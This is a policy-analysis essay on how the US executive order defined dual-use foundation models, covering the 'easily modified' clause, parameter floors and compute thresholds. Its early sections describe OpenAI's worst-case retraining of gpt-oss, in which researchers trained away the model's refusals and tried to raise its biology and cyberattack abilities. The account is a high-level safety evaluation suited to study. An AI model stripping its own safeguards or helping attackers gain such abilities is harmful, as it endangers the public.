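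Newer models may also gain less from modification after release, because developers now build in many of the same techniques beforehand. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to browse the web and work through long problems before publishing it. In the studies Davidson and colleagues reviewed, taking the most common of many answers greatly helped models with maths. When Wallace and colleagues tried this with the retrained gpt-oss on biology questions, it brought no further improvement. Maths and biology are different enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

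Data is a bigger obstacle to modifying a model than the argument implies. Wallace and colleagues wrote that training for the most advanced abilities takes careful work by specialists, and that some of their own biology data probably required more expertise than a novice would have. Even at OpenAI, they had no real, previously unknown software flaws to use as training examples.

The last step, from improvement to high performance, is the weakest. A model that rarely succeeds at a dangerous task can improve threefold and still be useless to an attacker. Whether retraining brings a model to high performance depends largely on how well it performed before, so it is important to know whether retraining uncovers an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one.

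Uncovering an ability usually takes little compute, because the model has already done the compute-intensive learning. Covering such a model also doesn't make the definition too broad, because the danger is real and only the refusals hide it. Any argument that the clause is too broad has to be about models that would need to learn something new, and the best evidence about those comes from the rest of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

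### OpenAI's worst-case retraining of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had Wallace and colleagues make it as dangerous as they could. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods on the larger of its two versions, which has nearly 120 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model of this quality from scratch. This goes well beyond an easy modification, so a model that stays below the definition's threshold after this much effort could not be "easily modified" to cross it.

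The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused requests, and its general ability held up. They then tried to make the model more capable in biology, by training it on specialist questions with access to the web, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level of risk.

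In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four main tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when R1 also had web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for that task.

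In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models succeeded without hints in five simulated computer networks used to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Other techniques added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the biology gains to the end of refusals and to web browsing. On their cybersecurity tests, the original model had never refused, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability, and browsing rarely helped. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on a promising approach. In this study, modifying the model helped mainly by uncovering abilities it already had, and teaching it new ones added little.

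OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little to the danger from models already available, and published the weights. A well-funded team had tried and failed to modify the model to meet OpenAI's own standard of High. By that standard, gpt-oss is a counterexample to the claim that the clause on easily modified models covers every large general model.

OpenAI had an interest in this answer, and it asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with each of the six that METR had marked as urgent. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

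METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published criteria for a High rating. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not say what they were. This is a serious gap, because the counterexample depends entirely on where the threshold is set. Before the gpt-oss tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. Someone who took "high levels of performance" to mean beating experts on most such tests could conclude that o3 had already passed the threshold, and that the retrained gpt-oss had too.

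The results also have limits. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple software around the model, so a better-equipped attacker might do more. Because they retrained only gpt-oss, their comparison probably understates what the other open models could do if retrained. OpenAI had filtered some biology material out of gpt-oss's original training data, and an attacker might put it back. But an OpenAI model trained without the same filtering scored about the same on biology, which suggests that restoring the material would not bring quick gains.

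METR pointed to another case that the study did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate purposes and publish the result, and someone else might then need only a small further change to misuse it. It is unclear whether the original model "could be easily modified" in such a case, since a company that meant no harm did the hard part. The clause has no rule for a series of modifications by different people.

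By September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* listed performance after hostile retraining among the things to evaluate before releasing a biological model. OpenAI had the resources to do this thoroughly for gpt-oss, but a university group or small company often did not, so under section 3(k) it would have had little way to show that its model fell outside the clause.

### Abilities found after release

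The argument for keeping the clause despite this burden is that a test of the model as released would go out of date. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, and the research that made step-by-step prompting well known appeared two years later. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on many tests, this technique improved performance as much as training with more than nine times the compute would, and it required no retraining. Nobody testing GPT-3 at its release could have measured an ability that people learned to draw out only in 2022.

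Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The order's modification clause similarly covers a model that is not yet dangerous but that a small change could make dangerous, and the word "easily" determines how small the change must be.

Vinh Nguyen made a stronger version of this case in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of short essays for the Council on Foreign Relations on the June 2026 order. He argued that the best AI systems "do not have fixed capability ceilings", because their behaviour changes with retraining, the software around them and the setting. A model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests could become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to an automated process and real computer networks. He wanted the new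 order's term "covered frontier models" to include the whole system, with its models, data and deployment, which amounts to the broad reading of "modified".

Matthew Ferren, the other essayist, adds that researchers have used open-weight systems to reproduce the kind of reasoning about software flaws for which Anthropic's Claude Mythos became known. He gives no figures to show that the open systems perform as well, but his account suggests that some dangerous ability could be achieved with models that had attracted less attention.

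Nguyen's premise that a model's capabilities have no fixed limit could also make the clause too broad. If nobody can say what any model might become, the clause covers every model, which is the objection that Garcia and colleagues' argument leads to. Nguyen himself warned that too broad a definition would take up the time of the few people able to do the evaluations. The gpt-oss results suggest that the limit is more fixed than he implies, at least over a few months and on one attacker's budget. His view is more convincing over several years, with new techniques.

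The two sides disagree mainly about how much future modification the definition should count. Before release, developers can find the abilities a model already has by testing it without its refusals and with the better prompts and additional software that NIST advised. For abilities that people might teach the model later, the definition needs some limit on the cost of teaching them, or every large model would qualify.

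### A rule based on the cost of retraining

The simplest limit would be a share of the compute used in the original training. Suppose the Commerce Department had ruled that a modification is easy if it takes no more than 1 percent of the operations used to train the model. The table applies this hypothetical rule to GPT-4, using the common outside estimate of its training compute, and to a model with 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The estimates are based on Nvidia A100 chips running at half their top speed and rented at $2 an hour.

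| Model | Original training, in operations | Easy modification, up to | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | about 356,000 | about $710,000 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 | about 1,400 | about $2,800 |

The rule counts a $710,000 modification of GPT-4 as easy but a $3,000 modification of the smaller model as hard. An easy modification of GPT-4 can use two and a half times as much computing as it took to train the smaller model.

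Orca, a model of this size, illustrates the problem. Davidson and colleagues describe how researchers fine-tuned it on answers written by stronger models, using about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly $8,000 on the assumptions above. This brought Orca close to ChatGPT across a broad range of tests, a gain equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning would not count as easy under the rule because it used nearly 3 percent of the original training compute. The same $8,000 of fine-tuning on GPT-4 would count, because it would use about 0.01 percent of that model's training compute.

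Raising the share to 3 percent would include Orca's retraining but would also allow more than $2 million for GPT-4. A fixed budget, such as $10,000 for any model, would set the same limit for both and better fit the idea of an attacker with limited means. However, it would need regular revision as the price of computing falls, and a well-funded government could spend far more. Neither rule covers changes that use no training, such as better prompts, or the human labour that made the maths checker expensive.

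According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the final text of California's SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That is more computation than GPT-4's entire training is estimated to have used. The threshold determined when a modified model became a new one, which matters for deciding who is responsible for it, but it did not measure how easy the modification was.

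The share rule works worst for small models, which cheap retraining can improve the most. Davidson and colleagues noted that learning from a stronger model's answers cannot improve the largest models, because they have nothing better to learn from, but it can quickly bring a small model closer to their level. Orca, with 13 billion parameters, would meet the parameter floor if "tens of billions" begins at 10 billion. If it begins at 20 billion, the modification clause could not bring Orca into the definition, no matter what retraining could make it do.

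## The floor of tens of billions of parameters

Whether Orca meets the parameter floor depends on where "tens of billions" begins. The floor is the closest section 3(k) comes to a numerical threshold, but the drafters didn't specify an exact number.

### What the phrase requires

The phrase "at least tens of billions of parameters" could put the floor at 10 billion, the smallest amount in the tens of billions. If the plural "tens" rules out a single ten, the floor is 20 billion. A higher figure is also possible, because when people say a project cost "tens of billions of dollars", they often mean 30 or 40 billion. The words "at least" call for a definite minimum, but the drafters followed them with a rough magnitude.

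Developers often release models in the disputed range. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, lists the sizes of several dozen open-weight models. Vicuna-13B and Qwen-14B, which have between 10 and 20 billion parameters, were already available when Biden signed the order, and Microsoft released Phi-4, with about 15 billion, in December 2024. Mistral Small 3, with 24 billion, and Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, meet the floor if it is 20 billion but not if it is 30 billion. Only the very common models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are clearly too small on every reading.

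The vagueness of "tens of billions" probably worried few developers while the order was in force, because the interim reporting rule was based on training compute instead. The drafters could still have removed the doubt by specifying a number.

### Where the number came from

Most of the definition's first half follows how AI researchers use the term "foundation model". Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues popularised the term in a 2021 Stanford University report, describing models that learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and that people can adapt to many tasks. NTIA's glossary, citing that report, notes that researchers use the term more broadly, "notably without" requiring tens of billions of parameters. The White House drafters therefore seem to have added the floor themselves, perhaps to put a size on "at scale".

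Section 3(k) doesn't explain why the floor is tens of billions of parameters. In the CNAS notes, Paul Scharre explains the definition's modification clause but doesn't discuss the floor. He does report that administration officials said they meant the compute trigger to catch future systems, not existing ones. The floor cannot have had the same purpose, since GPT-3 had exceeded it three years earlier with 175 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that the drafters wanted to exclude the many small models without having to examine them, but this is an inference.

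Seven weeks after the order, Representative Don Beyer's U.S. House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, repeated section 3(k)'s conditions almost word for word but set the floor at a model that "generally contains at least 1,000,000,000 parameters". This is a tenth or a twentieth of the order's figure, depending on how "tens of billions" is read, and the word "generally" would let in a model that falls a little short.

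The lower floor fits the 2023 bill's purpose. The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, set rules on what developers disclose about their training data, and its findings are about copyright lawsuits and biased or inaccurate answers. A model with 2 billion parameters can copy a photographer's work or give a biased answer about a loan. But the bill also kept the order's capability test, joined to the other conditions by "and", so a model of that size would still have had to perform well at tasks that could endanger national security. That test would have excluded nearly all the models that the lower floor let in.

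Beyer and two colleagues fixed this in the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, introduced in March 2026. The bill keeps the floor of one billion parameters in its definition of a foundation model but moves the capability test to a separate list that decides which companies have duties. A company is covered if its model passes the capability test, has over 10 million monthly users, has over 10 million monthly downloads, or took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company with a 2-billion-parameter chatbot would be covered if the chatbot had over 10 million monthly users.

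Both bills also let the commission change the numbers that decide which companies are covered, but not the floor. Nobody seems to have derived either floor by measuring what models of a given size can do. The two floors appear in nearly identical sentences but differ at least tenfold, which suggests that both were rough judgements.

### Counting the parameters of one model

Even with an exact floor, a developer would have to know which parameters to count. The smaller version of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI tried to make dangerous before releasing it, is a good test because it is so close to the floor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 20.91 billion parameters in total, of which 3.61 billion are "active".

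The gap arises because gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Each layer has 32 experts, and a component called a router picks four for each token. The experts hold 19.12 billion parameters in total, so the chosen ones hold 4/32 of that, or 2.39 billion. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, adds 0.64 billion. The two tables that turn tokens into numbers and back hold 1.16 billion, but OpenAI counts only the output table, 0.58 billion, as active. The active total is therefore 2.39 + 0.64 + 0.58 = 3.61 billion.

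| What the developer counts | Billions of parameters | Meets a floor of 10 billion? | Meets a floor of 20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every parameter | 20.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Everything except the two word tables | 19.8 | Yes | No |
| Active parameters only | 3.6 | No | No |

The order's use of "contains" favours counting all parameters, since the model contains all 32 experts in a layer even while 28 of them are idle. The larger gpt-oss has 116.8 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones, so a floor based on active parameters would have excluded it, even though OpenAI thought it worth making an elaborate attempt to misuse it.

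Neither the total nor the active parameter count measures ability well. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models do better than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters and worse than ordinary models with the same total. The total therefore overstates gpt-oss-20b's ability, and the active count understates it.

Compression also complicates the floor, because it makes a model easier to run without reducing its parameter count. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which would make gpt-oss-20b a file of about 42 gigabytes. OpenAI stored the experts' parameters at 4.25 bits each, which shrank the file to about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Ignoring compression makes sense if the floor is a proxy for ability, which this kind of compression reduces relatively little, but less sense if it is a proxy for how hard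 a model is to run. A model with more than 20 billion parameters now works on a good laptop.

The floor is harder to apply to a system made of several models. Suppose a company links three models of 8 billion parameters each, one to plan a task, one to write code and one to check it. Since section 3(k) concerns models and not whole systems, the natural reading is that each model counts separately, and none is large enough. A single mixture-of-experts model with the same total of 24 billion parameters would clear a floor of 20 billion, even though the two products might behave much alike.

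The order has no rule for whether to count a small add-on module alone or together with the model it modifies. In low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning, the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones to use alongside them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million, the add-on might use two blocks of 4,096 by 16, which have 131,072 parameters in total, or 0.8 percent as many. People can publish the add-on alone as a small file, though it does nothing without the original model. If someone trained an add-on that made a harmless model of 70 billion parameters dangerous, the combination would easily meet the floor, but the published add-on would be far below it.

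Outsiders often cannot count a model's parameters, because companies that keep their weights private rarely publish the number. Epoch AI's table has a figure for only one closed model, GPT-4, and that figure, 1.8 trillion, is an outside estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a way to infer a model's size from how many facts it knows. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, accuracy on a set of factual questions rises by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so models with 10 billion and 20 billion parameters would differ by only about 4.5 points. The method could probably tell a closed model of 8 billion parameters from one of 800 billion, but it would be little use in a dispute over a model near the point where "tens of billions" begins.

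### What a parameter can do

The more serious objection to the floor is that it stays fixed while models of any given size improve. The best-known attempt to measure this improvement is *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which defines a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to do equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. If a model with 7 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 21 billion would, its density is 3.

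To find the effective size, the researchers trained six reference models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They used these models to fit a curve that predicts a model's error on test questions from its size and training data. Models this small mostly score no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger published models to fit a second curve that predicts test scores from error. They could then work backwards through both curves from any model's score to find how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to match it.

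They did this for 29 open-weight models and five public tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose exponentially:

ln(ρ) = 0.007t + B

Here ρ is the highest density at a given date, t is time in days and B is a constant. Density doubles each time 0.007t grows by ln 2 (about 0.69), which takes 99 days, or about 3.3 months. For example, the researchers say that MiniCPM-1, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, matched or beat Mistral 7B from the previous September. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

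If the trend is right, density doubled about 4.2 times, an 18-fold increase, in the 448 days the order lasted. A floor of 20 billion parameters on the day Biden signed the order would have had to fall to about 1.1 billion by the day Trump revoked it to keep excluding models of the same ability. The lower number is close to the figure in Beyer's bill.

There are reasons not to take this literally. The reference models were tiny, so estimating the effective size of a large model means extending the curves far beyond the data they are based on. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the tests and reference models chosen. The tests are public and some date from 2020, so developers have had plenty of opportunity to train on similar questions. Half of the researchers also worked for ModelBest, and the team makes the MiniCPM models, so it had an interest in showing that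 small models can compete.

Facts also seem to be an exception. If the trend applied to them, a model of fixed size would gain about 15 percentage points a year on the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper attributes small models' large improvement in reasoning to more efficient use of the parameters that handle language and procedures, while a fact still takes up as much space in the model as before.

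If that is right, the floor is a better proxy for some dangers than for others. A small model should know less about obscure pathogens than a large one, however cleverly its developer trains it, but it may reason about a piece of code nearly as well. A small model can also easily reduce its disadvantage in facts by looking things up. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the larger version scored 14.9 percent and the smaller 10.9 percent without tools. With tools such as web browsing, the gap fell to 1.7 points. The biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which a model could answer once it was given the right textbook, also supports this.

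A company might try to escape the floor by training a model of 25 billion parameters and then shrinking it, either by pruning, which deletes the least useful parameters, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Xiao and colleagues also found that, in the cases they compared, both methods usually produced models of lower density than the originals. Shrinking a model below the floor therefore tends to reduce its ability by more than the drop in size alone would suggest. Later small models have benefited a good deal from distillation, however, and Epoch AI lists its success among the reasons they are catching up.

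### How far small models trail the best

Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that runs on one gaming graphics card to match the best model in the world. With the parameters compressed to about four bits each, the limit was 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch fitted one trend line to the leading models small enough for such cards and another to the leading models of any size, then measured the average gap between the lines.

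With data up to August 2025, the delay was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so test scores may understate the real gap.

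Most models near these limits would still exceed a floor of 10 or 20 billion parameters, so the delay alone does not show that the floor missed anything. The table below uses Epoch's figures for smaller models. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Release | Parameters | GPQA Diamond score | Above a floor of 10 / 20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
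| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31 | Yes / yes |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 30 | No / no |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 57.5 | Yes / no |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not listed | 75 | Presumably both |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61 | No / no |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 22 billion | 62 | Yes / yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not listed | 85 | Presumably both |

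Llama 3 8B nearly equalled GPT-4, but both were close to guessing, so the comparison means little. The DeepSeek model is better evidence. It is below the floor on every reading, yet in May 2025 it scored slightly higher than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released the previous September. On MMLU-Pro it tied with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of a year earlier. It therefore trailed OpenAI's models by eight to twelve months, about as much as models several times its size did, though small models' scores on tests of this kind may overstate their ability.

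The scores are also less exact than they look. OpenAI's model card gives gpt-oss-20b 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch lists 62 percent. The settings may have differed, and Epoch says developers' own results tend to be slightly higher than outside ones. Epoch's table also lists the model at 22 billion parameters, and OpenAI's at 20.9 billion.

Small models have kept improving in 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tracks the best model that a MacBook Pro could run at each date. Over 24 months, the leader's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. Such a laptop can hold files of over 100 gigabytes, so the gain includes models far above the floor. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters, is a more useful example. It takes up 14 gigabytes and scored 31, two points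 behind GLM-4.6, a Chinese model whose file is eight times larger. By total parameter count, Gemma 4 clears a floor of 20 billion but not one of 30 billion. By active count, it misses both.

In Epoch's table for 2025, gpt-oss-20b scores 49 on the index, higher than Gemma 4's score in 2026. Scores from different years are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces the index's component tests.

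### Small models and software flaws

None of these tests measures a dangerous ability. The most relevant dangerous ability is finding and exploiting software flaws, which made Claude Mythos notable. If small open models can do this as Mythos did, the floor excludes the systems that the cyber example in section 3(k) describes.

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-20b came close to the larger gpt-oss on competition programming but trailed it clearly on code editing. On problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, it earned a rating of 2516 when it could run its own code, compared with 2622 for the larger version and 2706 for the much stronger o3. On Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, it scored 34.2 percent and the larger version scored 44.4 percent. Competition problems are short and self-contained, which suits a small model. Programming skill is also only part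 of what a cyberattack requires. The larger gpt-oss failed to get through any of five simulated networks without hints.

Matthew Ferren gave no figures for the open-weight systems he compared with Mythos. Judging such a result also requires knowing how much help the model had. A model that is given one faulty function and asked whether anything is wrong with it has a far easier job than one that is given an entire operating system and has to decide where to look. The job is easier still if the researcher names the type of flaw, or gives the model fifty attempts and counts one success as a pass.

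Software can supply some of this help automatically. A short script can feed every function in a program to a small model, so the model never has to choose where to look. The difficulty is then false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and that the model flags that one but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The attacker would then need a way to pick out the one true report from about 500 false ones. A larger model that can test each report by building a working attack would do this much better. A small model's success at finding the known flaw in a short extract is therefore important, but without a false-alarm rate it doesn't show that the model could replace Mythos.

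The cyber case against the floor is therefore plausible but unproven. A dangerous system would most likely escape the definition by combining a small model with good surrounding software, because the software adds no parameters.

### The case for the floor, and how long it held

The floor's defenders can argue that it was a simple way to spare small developers, and that it sacrificed little safety because the most dangerous models at any given time have been large.

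The floor spared developers of small models a difficult assessment. Without it, a graduate student who trained a model of 3 billion parameters would have had to apply the capability test and its modification clause, with few means of doing so. Under the floor, the student needed to know only the model's size, which is fixed before training begins, when no capability test is possible.

The floor protected groups that trained their own small models from scratch for as long as the order lasted, but it worked less well for groups that modified someone else's model. Vicuna-13B, released in August 2023, came from LMSYS, a group with university roots, and would have been above a floor of 10 billion from the start. In January 2025, eleven days after the revocation, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1-32B, which they had fine-tuned from one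 of Alibaba's Qwen models. With 33 billion parameters, it was above the floor on almost any reading. A model's size was no longer a good guide to its maker's budget. Such groups would still have been outside the definition if their models did not meet the capability test, but they could no longer rely on the floor to avoid considering that test.

The transparency bills protect small developers more directly, by basing duties on how much a model is used. In the 2023 version, a provider had duties only if its model produced over 100,000 outputs a month or had over 30,000 monthly users. The sponsors of the 2026 version still present it as protecting "small deployers and researchers", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). A usage threshold suits consumer protection, where harm grows with the number of users, but it would not suit section 3(k), because a single user could do serious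 harm with a model that can help build a weapon.

The claim that the most dangerous models are large held up well while the order was in force, at least if the floor was 10 billion parameters. Among the models in Epoch's table released before January 20, 2025, none below that size scored above 30 percent on GPQA Diamond, while o1 scored 75 percent. If the floor was 20 billion, the claim was already weakening, because Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, had beaten the previous June's best score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54 percent. Nobody had shown that Phi-4 was dangerous, so the definition probably lost nothing by excluding it.

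Larger models are probably still more dangerous than smaller ones at any given time. The models whose developers reported the most alarming abilities in 2026 were their flagships, which are widely assumed to be large, although companies do not usually publish their sizes. But a definition aimed at danger also needs to cover smaller models that acquire the same abilities a year later, because those abilities are still dangerous.

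By a rough projection, models below every reading of the floor would match the abilities of Mythos between May and November 2027. Anthropic reported those abilities in April 2026. If Epoch's delay of 6 to 12 months applied to them, models that run on one gaming card would catch up between October 2026 and April 2027. Two more halvings, from 40 billion parameters to 10 billion, would take about seven months at the rate the Tsinghua researchers found. The DeepSeek model's results suggest that small models could catch up sooner, and the evidence on facts suggests that they could take much longer to match larger models' weapons knowledge. The projection also makes the large assumption that finding software flaws follows the same trend as answering exam questions. Defenders could use the months before small models catch up to repair many of the flaws that the larger models found.

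A parameter floor that is useful only for a time is worth having if someone can lower it later. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, which included the compute trigger. It gave no official the same power over the definition in section 3(k), so lowering the floor would have taken another order from the president.

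## The training-compute trigger and its mismatch with the definition

The compute trigger in section 4.2(b), unlike the parameter floor, was only an interim measure. The reporting requirement was to apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biological models, until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent technical conditions. The Commerce Department proposed conditions but does not seem to have finalized them, so the interim thresholds stayed in place until Trump revoked the order.

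The trigger is based on training compute, which a company can estimate before training begins, but the definition depends partly on capabilities that cannot be tested at that stage. The order does not explain how the trigger and the definition fit together, and its wording allows three readings.

### Three ways to read section 4.2(b)

The trigger may replace the definition for reporting purposes, so that a company must report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do. The words "any model" in section 4.2(b) support this reading, because nothing after them mentions danger or a wide range of uses.

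The trigger may instead narrow the definition. Section 4.2(a) concerns dual-use foundation models, so the secretary's conditions would pick out the largest of them. A company would then report only if its model met all five conditions in section 3(k) and was trained using more than 10^26 operations.

The trigger may instead be only evidence that a model could qualify under the definition. A model trained with that much computing may be dangerous, so its developer has to report before anyone knows whether it is, and tests may later show that it is harmless.

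| Model | Trigger replaces the definition | Trigger narrows it | Trigger is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 and dangerous | Report | Report | Report |
| Above 10^26 and harmless | Report | No report | Report, at least until tests clear it |
| Below 10^26 and dangerous | No report | No report | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because a company's own tests might show that a smaller model was dangerous. Section 4.2(a) would then seem to cover the company, but section 4.2(b) did not direct the secretary to collect its report.

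The word "potential" counts against the narrowing reading. The duty fell on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", and the word would be pointless if they had to report only on models that certainly met the definition. The Federal Register text also uses the word in the duty to report a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The order defines such a cluster only by the figures in section 4.2(b), so a potential cluster is one that exceeds them. If the word has the same meaning for models, a potential dual-use foundation model is any model above the trigger.

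But the order dropped the word "potential" when it listed the information companies had to supply, which concerned the training, weights and test results of "dual-use foundation models". If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and honestly concluded that it did not meet the definition's capability test, the order, read literally, required the company to report but gave it nothing to report on.

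Section 4.2(c) has a clearer version of the same idea. It directed the secretary to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the secretary wrote a better test, a model "shall be considered to have" that potential if it required more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a single-site cluster with very fast connections and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

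Here the drafters explicitly used compute as a proxy for a dangerous capability. They did not use the same wording in section 4.2(b), which leaves some doubt about whether they meant the same thing there.

The added cluster condition also makes the test for foreign customers narrower. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at half speed, completes 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Large training runs often last months, so a customer could pass 10^26 on a cluster a third of that size and stay outside the test. An American company doing the same on its own machines would have had to report, which is strange because the section on foreign customers was about foreign hackers.

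### What it takes to reach 10^26 operations

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations.

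The number of tokens is the developer's choice. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind found that a fixed computing budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Writing N for the number of parameters, training compute is then:

6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Training a model with 10 billion parameters, the lowest reading of the parameter floor, takes 120 × (10^10)² = 1.2 × 10^22 operations, about 1/8,000 of the 10^26 trigger. A model with 20 billion parameters takes 4.8 × 10^22, about 1/2,000 of the trigger. The formula reaches 10^26 only at about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens.

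Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula, that took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, 60 times as many as the 10-billion-parameter model above would need. Even so, Meta would have had to use about 140 times as much text to exceed the trigger.

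The parameter floor therefore had almost no effect on reporting, because any language model that could realistically exceed the trigger was far above the floor, however the floor is interpreted. Even a developer that trained on 100 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as Meta used, would need a model with about 167 billion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

Mixture-of-experts models widen the gap between parameter count and training compute. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens. Only the active parameters are used in the computation, so training takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, about one-eleventh of the trigger. An ordinary model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and its developer would have to report it, although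 both models exceed the parameter floor by the same wide margin.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the best-known critique of the trigger, Hooker (2024) objected that no policy specified whether to count the compute for every expert or only for the active ones, and she recommended counting it all. This ambiguity matters less than it seems, because the router sends different tokens to different experts, and the 9 × 10^24 operations already include every expert's training. It would matter more if a regulator confused a model's total size with the work done to train it.

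### Which models have crossed the line

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 operations to train. The table compares some of them with the trigger. GPT-3 is too small for the list, so its figure comes from the formula, using 175 billion parameters and the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI reported.

| Model | Training compute, in operations | Quality of the estimate | Share of the trigger |
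|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10^23 | Calculated from published figures | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | 64% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | No figure, probably less than GPT-4.5 | | Probably under 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 150% |
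| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | 460% |

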